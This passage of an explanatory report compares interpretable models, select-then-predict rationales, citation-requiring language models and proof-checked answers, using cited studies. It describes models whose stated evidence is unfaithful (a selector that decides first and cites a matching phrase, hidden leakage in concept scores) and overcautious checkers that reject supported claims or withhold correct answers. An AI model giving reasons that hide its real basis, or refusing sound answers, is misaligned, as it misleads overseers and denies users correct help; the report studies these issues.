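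The main data cover only people who had obtained a card, so they have the selective labels problem. A targeted summary works only if the regulator knows where to look, because the lender can do what it wants in the part the summary leaves out. And a summary of the whole model doesn't tell an applicant why she was refused.

### Rules that pool unlike people

Simple rules can make decisions less fair as well as less accurate, even though people often defend them as fairer because anyone can inspect them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove this in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* for rules that choose applicants when one group is disadvantaged. A simple rule, such as a short decision tree, uses only some features and gives all applicants who match on those features their average score. For any such rule, there is a more complex one that is never worse and that, for some number of places, selects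 both better applicants and more people from the disadvantaged group.

They illustrate this with a college that stops reading admissions essays. The college has 100 places and 1,000 applicants with the same grades, half of them from a disadvantaged group. Of the students who write strong essays, 90% would graduate, compared with 50% of the others. In the advantaged group, 300 of the 500 applicants wrote strong essays, but in the disadvantaged group only 100 did.

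| Who gets the places | Expected graduates | Places for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by lottery, ignoring essays | 66 | 50 |
| Strong essays, ignoring group | 90 | 25 |
| Strong essays from the disadvantaged group | 90 | 100 |
| Advantaged group, ignoring essays | 74 | 0 |

The lottery is the simple rule, and the third rule does better on both counts. The simple rule does the most harm to the 100 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, because the college no longer reads the essays that would help their case.

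The last row illustrates a second theorem. While the college reads essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict who will graduate. If it stops reading them, the group helps predict the quality of the unread essay, so a college that cares only about graduation has a reason to favour advantaged applicants. Something similar may have happened when American cities and states stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks then grew significantly. One interpretation is that employers began to use race in place of the missing information.

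These theorems don't mean that a complex model is always fairer than a simple one. The third rule uses group membership, which the law may forbid. The second rule avoids this and produces more graduates than the lottery, but it halves the number of places that go to the disadvantaged group.

The proofs also need several assumptions:

- People with the same features are equally qualified, whatever their group.
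- Every combination of features occurs in both groups.
- The better a combination of features, the more the advantaged group is over-represented among the people who have it.
- No two different pools have the same average by coincidence.
- Each pool's score is its true average.

Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, gets a similar result without the third assumption. He measures fairness by counting wrongful rejections and acceptances, giving more weight to those that hurt the disadvantaged group. The last assumption probably matters most in practice. If someone has to estimate the averages from limited data, a complex rule may pick up noise, and the simple rule can then be better.

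### Models that must use named concepts

Some developers build the explanation into the model's structure. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first scores an image on concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A model that checks moles for cancer might score size, colour and shape. A doctor can read the scores, correct one that looks wrong and see how the prediction changes.

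The design works well if the named concepts contain everything that matters. Doctors have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape, but Robbins (2019) points out in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that it is hard to put into words what malignant moles look like. Suppose 200 moles score the same on every named concept, and the 20 malignant ones have a texture that nobody has named. The model has to give all 200 the same 10% risk, so the clinic can either remove them all for testing or leave them all and miss 20 cancers. Leaving out the texture has the same effect as leaving the essay unread, except that the developers may not know they have left anything out.

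Information about the texture can still reach the second stage, through what researchers call leakage. The first stage usually gives each concept a score between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no. If developers train both stages together, training favours any scores that make the final answer more accurate. The first stage might learn to score shape at 0.71 when the texture is present and 0.70 when it is absent, and the second stage can then use the difference.

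Leakage helps the patients in this example, because the model can now find the 20 cancers. But the model's stated reason, an irregular shape, is no longer faithful. A doctor who corrects the shape score to 1 also unknowingly deletes the hidden signal, which may make the prediction worse. Developers won't detect the leakage by testing accuracy, because leakage raises accuracy.

Developers can round every score to 0 or 1, which removes most of the room for hidden signals but also groups the 200 moles together again. Another option is to add a score, openly left unnamed, that can capture whatever the concepts miss. The explanation is then incomplete, but a doctor can see how much each prediction depends on the unnamed score and look more closely at cases that depend on it heavily.

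### Letting rules decide the easy cases

An operator can use different kinds of models for different cases. In a hybrid model, a short list of rules decides the cases it covers and a black box decides the rest. The rules' coverage is then the share of decisions that anyone can fully explain.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, built a hybrid to predict whether offenders in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. It had three rules:

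- Aged 30 or over with no earlier crimes: won't reoffend.
- Aged 24 to 30 with more than five earlier crimes: will reoffend.
- Aged 30 or over with one to three earlier crimes: won't reoffend.

In the hybrid model, simple rules decided 43% of cases and a black box decided the rest. The hybrid was right 68.1% of the time, better than the black box on its own. Ferry and colleagues think simple rules help by preventing the model from fitting noise. On two census datasets, rules could decide about 70% of cases before accuracy fell below the black box's level.

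Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, measured how accuracy changed as rules or simple linear formulas were used to decide more of the cases. They also trained ordinary simple models, most with fewer than 30 rules, to decide every case.

| Prediction | Best black box | Best simple model | Accuracy as the explained share grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 86.2% | 85.0% | Almost flat up to about half of cases, then fell |
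| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | Rose slightly up to about 80%, then fell quickly |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | Fell steadily |
| Whether New York police frisk someone | 70.2% | 67.9% | Fell steadily |

The table leaves out one linear model that predicted delinquency with 90.9% accuracy, because it used 303 coefficients and nobody could realistically follow it.

The delinquency results suggest that banning the black box can reduce accuracy slightly on average but much more for some people. A hybrid model explained 80% of cases with two rules and was right 90.6% of the time overall. The best simple model was right 88.6% of the time, so requiring an explanation for everyone lowers accuracy by 2 points. If the simple model does as well as the hybrid on the 80% of cases that the rules explain, the whole loss falls on the remaining fifth, where the error rate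 rises by 10 points. This is a rough estimate, since Wang and Lin didn't report errors separately for that fifth.

Short rules handle these cases badly, but a social worker might find some of them easy to explain in a paragraph.

Hybrids also let people focus their checking. Ferry and colleagues suggest that experts could certify the rules and then regularly review only the decisions the black box makes. A ban on black boxes, by contrast, requires an explanation in the hard cases even when the best one available is poor.

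### Do simple models really predict worse?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She holds that on structured data (tables of meaningful features such as age and income), a carefully built interpretable model is often as accurate as a black box. Many different models tend to fit such data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

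If she is right, a ban on black boxes does little harm and has a large benefit. The rules a person reads in a simple model are the rules it uses to decide, so the explanation is faithful. A separate explanation of a black box, such as one produced by the LIME method described earlier, can be wrong about what the model does.

The evidence supports her on some tasks. In Wang and Lin's comparison, the best simple model came within 2.3 points of the best black box on three of four tasks, but was almost 10 points behind on the fourth, coupons. More recent results from Ferry and colleagues support her for most cases in two census datasets. They searched for the best possible rule list, whereas earlier methods had settled for a good one. Better search may narrow the remaining gaps, but even with theirs, accuracy fell when rules had to decide nearly every case.

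In the credit study, the lender's simple model had 18% more prediction error than its unconstrained black box. This is weak evidence against Rudin, because a formula that uses only five of 518 variables is much cruder than the models she recommends. The disagreement is partly about how simple a model has to be. If a regulator accepted 30 variables instead of five, the model might lose far less accuracy.

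Rudin's claim is about structured data, and it is harder to defend for images, where a pixel means nothing by itself. It can also be hard to defend for text. When Wang and Lin predicted whether readers would find online reviews of doctors useful, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster as they used simple models for more of the reviews.

Two models with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes. A lender could replace a black-box model with an equally accurate scorecard and still shift errors from common kinds of applicant to unusual ones. To rule this out, the lender would have to compare the two models' errors group by group.

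### Does demanding explanations make machine learning pointless?

Robbins thinks that a general demand for explicable AI is self-defeating. When a model rejects a loan application, for example, a list of reasons is useful only if a person can tell whether those reasons are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, he argues, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He concludes that people should use machine learning only for decisions that don't require an explanation, and hand-written rules for the rest.

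Someone can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to use them. A loan officer may accept both income and debt as reasons without knowing how much debt is too much at each income, or which of the hundreds of variables in a credit file add useful information. An algorithm can learn both from data. The one that produced the three reoffending rules selected them from 230 candidates, and a person who had understood every candidate beforehand could still have had no idea which three to pick.

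Recognising a bad reason is also easier than listing all the good ones. When Ferry and colleagues trained hybrids to predict employment, several learned a rule that older women don't have jobs. A reviewer who saw this rule in a lending model could object to the use of sex without knowing what the right rule would be.

Robbins does consider reasons that nobody expected. If a diagnostic model relied on a specific eye colour, doctors could investigate the link and, if it turned out to be real, add it to a hand-written program. He accepts that explanations help with this kind of discovery but denies that they can justify the decision in the meantime. His argument is strongest here. If a checker accepts only considerations that people have already approved, the model can't act on a new one, and a patient whose diagnosis depends on it has to wait for the research.

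His proposal to require explanations for particular decisions, rather than for AI in general, also fits the evidence from hybrid systems, which can explain some of their decisions and leave others unexplained. But it is hard to say which decisions can go unexplained. He includes the mole classifier's, partly because it outperforms dermatologists and partly because a positive result leads only to a biopsy, but a false negative can leave a cancer untreated.

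Robbins notes that the classifier performs poorly on dark skin, but says this has nothing to do with explicability because the model doesn't use skin colour as a reason. Explaining a single diagnosis would probably not reveal the problem, but comparing error rates between patients with light and dark skin would.

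## How do models behave when they must cite the evidence for each answer?

A developer who doesn't want to give up a complex model can make it cite the part of the text that supports each answer. A person can then check one sentence of a long document without understanding the model. Some classifiers enforce this requirement strictly by hiding everything except the cited words from the part of the model that gives the answer. Language models usually write an answer and attach a quotation, and a person or program then checks whether the quotation supports the answer.

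### Classifiers that see only what they cite

In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and marks some of the words. A predictor then receives only the marked words and gives the answer. Researchers call the marked words a faithful rationale because the predictor had no other text to base its answer on.

Lei and colleagues introduced this design in 2016. They trained both parts together, on texts labelled with the right answer but not with the words that matter. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, use a slightly modified version of their training objective. For each text, training minimises the expected value, over the selections that the selector might make, of

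prediction error + λ₁ × max(0, s − d) + λ₂ × b

Here s is the share of words the selector keeps, d is the share it can keep without penalty, and b is how often the selection starts or stops, relative to the length of the text. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly training favours short and unbroken rationales. Such rationales are easy to read, but the penalties discourage the selector from citing evidence scattered across a text.

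In this invented café review, no single sentence gives the verdict: "The coffee was lukewarm. My chair wobbled. Nobody cleared the tables. The cake was nice. I queued for ages to pay." Suppose the odds of a bad rating start even, each complaint doubles them and each compliment halves them. The four complaints and one compliment then make a bad rating 8 times as likely as a good one, so a model that reads the whole review can be 89% sure. If the selector passes on only one complaint, the odds are 2 to 1 and the predictor can be 67% sure. If a review said "worst café in town", the predictor could be almost as sure from that phrase alone as from the full text.

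### How much accuracy do they lose?

Most experiments with these classifiers date from before 2025 and use small models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Jain and colleagues found joint training unstable, so they built FRESH, which trains the parts separately. FRESH first trains an ordinary model on full texts and estimates how much each word affected that model's predictions. It then keeps the highest-scoring words or passage and trains a new predictor on those alone. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here give every possible answer equal weight.

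| Task | Average length in words | Share kept | Full text | Best version of FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Topic of a news item | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Result of a medical trial | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

These results are evidence against a large general drop in performance. On three of the five tasks, FRESH lost 3 points or less while hiding at least 70% of the text from the predictor. The table slightly overstates FRESH's performance, because the last column reports the best of four versions for each task. The loss was greatest for single sentences, where the predictor saw only three or four words.

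Jain and colleagues also gave people the predictor's task. People judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 92% of the time from FRESH's passages and 84% of the time from passages picked at random, because a long review repeats its verdict so often that almost any passage is enough. On questions about a text, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's selection and 87% of the time with the sentences that human annotators had marked. Citing evidence is therefore hard when an answer depends on combining particular pieces of a text, but not necessarily when the text is merely long.

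### Groups of people and kinds of evidence

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, looked for gaps between demographic groups. They trained three select-then-predict methods to identify a person's medical profession from a short biography, and to use the facts of a court case to identify which human right a state had violated. They compared biographies of men with those of women, and cases against Eastern European states with cases against other states.

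| | Overall F1, full text | Overall F1, three methods | Gap between groups, full text | Gap, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 88.1 | 85.3, 86.4, 86.1 | 2.0 | 1.7, 3.1, 3.0 |
| Human-rights cases | 83.5 | 81.8, 83.1, 82.8 | 0.2 | 0.6, 2.5, 0.8 |

Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. The gap between groups widened in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 points, and the test sets held only 1,000 biographies and 500 cases. These results are best read as giving no clear evidence that errors shifted from one group to another.

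But demographic group is different from how easily evidence can be cited. A woman's biography can mention her operating theatre as plainly as a man's, and a case against any state can depend on one clear fact or on a long pattern of conduct. Testing for displacement onto hard-to-cite cases requires sorting the texts by how concentrated or spread out their evidence is.

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) come closest to testing this in *Why do you think that?*. Their model makes a separate prediction from each sentence of a document and keeps the prediction it is most confident about, so every answer is based on a single sentence. They tried it on three datasets with very different kinds of evidence.

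| Dataset | Evidence | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, one sentence | One sentence, trained on human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: checking claims | One sentence is enough for 99% of claims | 90.2% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| MultiRC: questions about a passage | Every question needs at least two sentences | 67.7% | 66.8% | 69.1% |
| Movies: sentiment of film reviews | Praise and complaints mixed together | 90.1% | 60.6% | 85.8% |

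Citing one sentence did not hurt the model's performance when one sentence was enough, but it lowered performance by almost 30 points on mixed reviews. One negative review praises the actors and a subplot for four sentences before concluding that "the film ultimately fails". Read alone, each of those four sentences makes the review look positive. The model recognised 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones, so most of its errors were on positive reviews.

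The last column suggests that much of this loss in accuracy was avoidable. When Glockner and colleagues also trained the model on sentences that people had marked as evidence, it recovered most of the lost accuracy while still citing only one sentence. Many reviews contain a sentence that sums up the verdict, but without this training the model had not learned to select it. FRESH lost only a point on film reviews when it could keep 30% of each one. A small training set and very long reviews probably also made the task harder for the one-sentence model.

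The MultiRC result is more surprising, because one sentence should never be enough to answer its questions. Glockner and colleagues sorted the questions by how many of three one-sentence models answered them correctly. The ordinary model, which read the whole text, had an F1 score of 93 on the questions that all three got right and 12 on the 641 that none did. So the ordinary model was apparently failing to combine sentences too, and requiring a model to rely on one sentence took away little that the ordinary model had been using. Some of those 641 questions may be confusing or mislabelled. A current model that can combine sentences would have more to lose from being limited to one.

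### Misleading and unfamiliar text

Hiding most of a text could also protect the predictor from distractions. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted a misleading sentence into each text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. The table compares an ordinary model with VIB, one of the two main select-then-predict methods they tested.

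| Task | Ordinary model, before and after | VIB, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 |
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 |

Chen and colleagues count select-then-predict models as doing better on four of the five tasks because their scores fell less under attack. That is generous for SQuAD, where VIB, one of these models, was 10 points behind before the attack and still behind after it. On beer reviews, the select-then-predict models' scores fell much less than the other models' scores.

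The model failed on hotels because the task was to judge cleanliness. When the inserted sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", the selector picked out that adjective 98.5% of the time. A model that must quote evidence is therefore especially vulnerable to irrelevant remarks that look like perfect quotations. Training on human-marked evidence didn't help either. On MultiRC, it raised the rate at which the selector cited the inserted sentence from 36% to 59%.

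In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained models on one kind of review and tested them on another, in twelve combinations. HardKuma, a select-then-predict model, showed no significant difference from a full-text model in nine combinations, and FRESH showed none in five. The study used only five training runs per model, so it could have missed moderate differences. Some losses were large. For example, FRESH models trained on Yelp reviews and tested on sentences about films scored 59.3 with the word-scoring method that usually worked best, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model.

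### A selector that decides first

The selector could work out the verdict before it picks a complaint, although the café example assumed that it doesn't. It reads the whole review, and nothing in the training objective prevents this. It could add up the complaints, conclude that the rating is bad and pass on "My chair wobbled". The predictor would learn to answer "bad" whenever it receives a complaint. The system would be as accurate as one that reads everything, but its citation would suggest that the wobbly chair determined the rating.

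Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. In their thought experiment, an ordinary classifier judges the full text. The selector then passes the predictor the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor can recover the verdict by counting the words. Because these rationales are obviously nonsense, Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that is harder to catch, in which the selector reaches a verdict first and then passes on the three most positive or three most negative words to match it.

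The real reason for an answer may also be one that people would object to. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. A selector that has learned to associate Iran with bad reviews could decide on that basis and then cite "disappointed". The answer would have changed if the film had been about Hawaii, but a checker could not tell this from the citation.

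Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of this in trained models. They trained another model to guess the answer from only the positions the selector had marked in a text, without the words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for a model of Lei and colleagues' type and 54% for FRESH. This shows that the positions carry information about the answer, which could happen if, for instance, critics put praise and blame in different places, but it doesn't show that the predictor uses that information.

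It can also be hard to predict which words a model will cite. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "great leaps" with "big leaps", and kept the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. The cited words still changed in 23% of these cases for one model and 34% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match the cited words to the two versions of a sentence and got 45 of 80 right, barely better than guessing.

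If the selector decides on an answer before choosing the evidence, the model can still be right when the evidence is scattered, but the rationale is unfaithful, as with leakage in the earlier mole example. So when an experiment finds no loss of accuracy, the model may be working well under the requirement or getting around it.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order openly. The predictor answers from the full text, the selector finds a passage that supports the answer, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from the passage alone. Because the citation comes after the decision, this method doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also can't improve a decision unless the operator withholds answers for which no short passage passes this check. Zheng and colleagues prefer evidence that comes before the answer, and worry that a predictor may respond arbitrarily to fragments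 unlike its training texts.

### Language models that quote a source or decline

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind that also answers first and cites afterwards. The system sends a question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes an answer and a quotation from them. Software can force the quotation to match the page word for word. A second model, trained on about 33,000 human comparisons of answers, scores up to 64 attempts, and the system shows the highest-scoring one.

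Human raters judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether its quotation was enough to show it was true. GopherCite's best versions met both standards on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. On the factual questions, the first attempt met both standards only 50% of the time, so choosing among attempts made a large difference. Every system in these tests supplied evidence, so the results don't show whether having to quote made the answers more accurate.

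Menick and colleagues then let the system reply "I don't know" when its best attempt scored below a threshold. When it answered 70% of questions, the share of good answers rose to about 90% on factual questions and 80% on explanations. Because 80% of all its factual answers were good, a little over half of those it withheld must have been good, compared with about a third of the withheld explanations. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the user's alternatives, and a user who can open a search engine loses little.

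### True answers with nothing to quote

A quotation can support a false answer. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers reasonable and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative, compared with 21% for the ordinary Gopher model, which gave no quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

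Careless rating explains part of this, since the raters' comments suggest they knew that such answers weren't literally true. But Menick and colleagues also identify a deeper cause. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model can quote an official slogan for the false answer but has nothing to quote for the true one. The requirement therefore favoured whichever answer had been written down. When asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because someone had written an article debunking the myth.

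Some true claims are hard to quote even when the sources contain everything needed. To show that no US president was an AI researcher, a model would have to list the occupation of every president. No quotation can show that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Menick and colleagues suggest checking negative claims through debate, in which a claim stands if an opposing model can't find a counterexample, but statistical claims would need a stronger method.

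### What citing does to newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 compares answers with and without citations more directly. In *OmniTrace* (2026), researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, sound and video, to add a citation after each sentence. Its accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%. It gave a valid citation in 82% of its responses about documents but only 31% of those about videos, where it had to give a time instead of quoting a line.

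The citations were also poor evidence of what the model had used. The researchers measured the effect of hiding the cited material, then of hiding an equal amount of material chosen by their own tracing method. Hiding the traced material had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the cited material for documents, and 3.1 times for audio. In 32 of 120 audio responses that contained a time span, the model had copied the example from its instructions. Other models did better in some cases, so the problem is not inherent to citing.

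*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models cited least often on yes/no questions, in every dataset and setting, because they tended to answer directly and stop. In the two stricter settings, a system whose citation is still invalid after three retries replies that it cannot answer from the documents. The least strict setting scored higher on yes/no questions, but the paper treats those higher scores as a failure to cite, arguing that a correct answer without a source is not good enough. The stricter settings therefore lose some correct answers, which matters to a user who only wants to know whether two drugs are safe together.

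Training a model to cite can also make its answers less accurate. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that a model trained on answers with citations was correct less often than one trained on the same answers without citations. The paper's method, which gives the model more information about what each citation marker refers to, largely avoided this loss, so the loss may come more from poor training than from citing itself.

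Models that cite more don't necessarily cite more accurately. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined AI agents that write research reports. OpenAI's models completed every task and cited the most, but only 39% to 59% of their citations passed a factual check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 77% but completed fewer tasks. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and a comparison between companies can't show that citing more causes errors. The results are consistent with the tradeoff between coverage and selective risk.

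A correct citation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), a small model that cited documents from memory named the right document but gave the wrong answer in 6.2% of cases. A checker that only confirms the source would accept those wrong answers.

### Checkers that want everything spelled out

Organisations increasingly use another model to check whether a source supports a claim, and that model applies its own standard of support. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of a document that says water boils at 212°F and a claim that it boils at 100°C. A specialised checker with 7 billion parameters rejected the claim, apparently because "100°C" didn't appear in the document.

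Rao and Callison-Burch trained a much smaller checker, with 1 billion parameters, and categorized its mistakes. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from overcaution, meaning that it rejected a supported claim because the source didn't state every part explicitly. It rejected one claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project partly because the document never mentioned the number 1,000. A larger checker might behave differently.

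On general claims, its most common mistake was the opposite one, accepting claims that shared many words with the source but didn't follow from it. Its next most common mistake was failing to combine evidence from several sentences. A checker that makes these mistakes passes false claims that repeat a source's wording and rejects true claims that require reasoning, so it makes a system look most reliable on the claims that are easiest to quote.

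An operator might not learn this from the checker's test scores. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning on a popular collection of nine test sets, and found that most examples needed only a search for a matching passage. The proportion varied widely between sets, and in one set of news summaries about half the examples required combining information. They also dropped the 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official label, which may have removed some of the harder ones. Before relying on a checker, an operator should test it separately on supported claims that need a calculation, a unit conversion or two distant sentences, and count how many it rejects.

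## What happens when an answer must come with a machine-checked proof?

A person or model that checks quotations can wrongly accept a claim because it shares wording with the source, or reject a true claim because its units were converted. A program that checks formal proofs avoids both mistakes because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Proof is therefore the strictest form of justification an operator can demand, and often the hardest to supply.

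### Code that carries its own proof

The computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the late 1990s, at first with Peter Lee. They wanted an operating system to be able to run a stranger's program at full speed in its most protected area. Monitoring a program slows it down, and a signature shows only who wrote it, so they asked the producer to attach a proof of safety instead. The method has four steps:

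1. The user publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, small programs that pick out network messages, the policy let a filter read only the message and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and always finish.
2. The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's computer works through the program and builds a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
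4. A small checker confirms that the attached proof really proves that formula, and the program then runs without monitoring.

Checking a proof is quick, even when finding it takes a lot of work. In Necula and Lee's tests with packet filters, checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The user doesn't have to trust the producer or the software that found the proof. The producer also can't submit a proof of something irrelevant, because the user's own computer builds the formula that must be proved.

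Without a valid proof, the user refuses the program even if it is safe. Suppose a program squares a whole number, divides the result by 4 and uses the remainder to look up an entry in a table whose only entries are numbered 0 and 1. The program is safe, because a square never leaves a remainder of 2 or 3. But a proof-finding tool that uses only the fact that remainders are below 4 will fail to prove this. For programs in general, no sound set of rules can prove every safe program safe, so some safe programs will be refused.

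Refusals of safe programs needn't do much harm. The producer can add a line that stops the program if the remainder is above 1. The line never takes effect, but it makes the proof easy. The requirement has then led the producer to write code that is easier to justify but very slightly slower. The user can also run a refused program under monitoring, which is slow but still safe. An AI agent that acted only on proof might have no such fallback.

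### From a question to a proof

A question in ordinary language doesn't come with a formula that a computer can build automatically. Someone has to write the formal statement, and that is now usually a language model. Suppose the question is "What is the 2003rd odd number?" and a model answers 4005. A system can try to prove the answer in Lean, a formal language with a small proof-checking program at its core. It has to do three things:

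- translate the question and answer into a formal statement, such as 2 × 2003 − 1 = 4005;
- type-check the statement, which confirms that it is grammatical and that every object in it is of a suitable kind;
- search for a proof that Lean accepts.

A true answer can fail at any of these stages. The translator may produce no usable statement, because some ideas are hard to express in Lean. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe* that Lean handles number theory and algebra well but can struggle with geometry and combinatorics. The translator may also get the statement wrong. In Lean, dividing 125 by 9 as whole numbers gives 13, because whole-number division drops the remainder. A translator that doesn't declare the numbers as fractions can therefore turn a true answer of 125/9 into a false statement.

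Lean may reject the statement during type-checking because it refers to something missing from the library. Even if the statement is true and well formed, the search may run out of time before it finds a proof.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, recorded how far 1,403 candidate answers to 378 problems got.

| How far the answer got | Answers | Share |
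|---|---|---|
| No usable Lean statement | 741 | 53% |
| Statement failed the type-check | 251 | 18% |
| Statement passed, but no proof found | 271 | 19% |
| Proved | 140 | 10% |

Many of these answers were wrong and should have gone unproved. But 71% of them dropped out before the system tried to prove anything, so the lack of a proof is almost no evidence of whether they were right.

Breaking a solution into small steps makes each proof easier. Liu and colleagues translate each step into a separate formal statement, and existing provers proved more than 80% of these statements within a limited number of attempts. They don't treat an unproved step as wrong. A small neural network converts the whole sequence of outcomes (proved, unproved, untranslatable or not worth checking) into a score, which they combine with another model's rating of the solution.

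### Proofs for 28% of the problems

Bourigault and colleagues used MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style school problems, but left out 122 that needed a diagram, asked for a proof or had an answer that software couldn't put into a standard form. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each remaining problem, and the researchers grouped these by final answer. A second model of the same size, trained for general coding, translated the four most common answers into Lean. The system then tried a fixed set of standard proof methods for up to 20 seconds each. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would do better.

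The system proved at least one answer for 105 of the 378 problems, or 28%. The proved answer was much more reliable when most of the 32 solutions had reached it. Bourigault and colleagues call the share of solutions with a proved answer "proved coverage". This differs from coverage, the share of problems the system decides.

| Proved coverage | Problems | Problems with a proof | Proved answer right |
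|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 283 | about 10 | 20% |
| 25% to 50% | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

The 20% in the first row is only about two right answers out of ten, so the exact figure means little. But it is striking that any wrong answer could come with a machine-checked proof, and here most of the answers with one were wrong.

The high accuracy in the last row may come from agreement among the solutions as well as from the proofs, because high proved coverage also means that most of the solutions agreed. Agreement is good evidence even without a proof. Choosing the most common answer was right 91% of the time. A system that abstained when too few solutions agreed answered 89% of the problems and was right on 97% of those. Switching to the proved answer whenever there was one lowered accuracy over all problems from 91% to 89%, because some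 of the proofs supported a wrong answer that few solutions had reached.

#### A guarantee that needs many proofs

Bourigault and colleagues built a selector that accepts a proved answer only if enough solutions support it and it leads the most popular unproved answer by a large enough margin. They tested the selector on 151 problems with known answers, aiming for 95% confidence that no more than 15% of accepted answers would be wrong.

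How many problems it accepts matters a great deal. If a selector accepts m test problems and gets them all right, statistics still allow a true error rate of up to

1 − α^(1/m)

where α is the permitted chance that the guarantee is false. With α at 5%, the limit falls below 15% once the selector has got 19 out of 19 right. But the stricter version of the method tries 125 combinations of thresholds and divides the 5% among them, which leaves 0.04% for each. It then needs 49 right out of 49. With the general coding model as translator, the selector accepted only about 21% of problems, or 32 of the 151, so the stricter version could not have succeeded even with a perfect record. It failed on all 20 random splits of the data. A less strict version, which fixes the thresholds on separate problems first, succeeded on 12.

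The researchers then replaced the translator with Goedel-Prover-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model specially trained in formal proof. The share of problems with a proof rose from 28% to 79%, and the stricter version succeeded on 17 of the 20 splits. The selector accepted about 48% of problems and was right on 98% of those. A 32-billion-parameter version of the same translator led to proofs for only 64% of problems. Its statements passed the type-check about as often, but the fixed proof methods proved fewer of them. It may have written fuller statements that were harder to prove, though the researchers didn't test this.

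Even the better result compares poorly with ordinary confidence, which gave 97% accuracy on almost twice as many problems. An operator could use the same statistics to certify a confidence threshold. Proofs would be more useful where the model's solutions agree on wrong answers, but the system found them less often on harder problems. On problems from the AMC and AIME, two American school competitions, the most common answer was right 40% of the time, and the system found a proof for only 11% of the test problems.

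#### What a missing proof shows

With the general translator, the selector withheld answers to about 79% of problems. Based on the reported accuracies, the most common answer was still right on about 90% of these problems, compared with 91% of all problems. The lack of an accepted proof was therefore almost no evidence that an answer was wrong.

One of the withheld problems asked for the product of four cosines. The right answer is 1/16, and 84% of the model's solutions reached it, but the system couldn't turn the trigonometry into a valid Lean statement. An operator who treated the missing proof as a failed test would have thrown away a correct answer.

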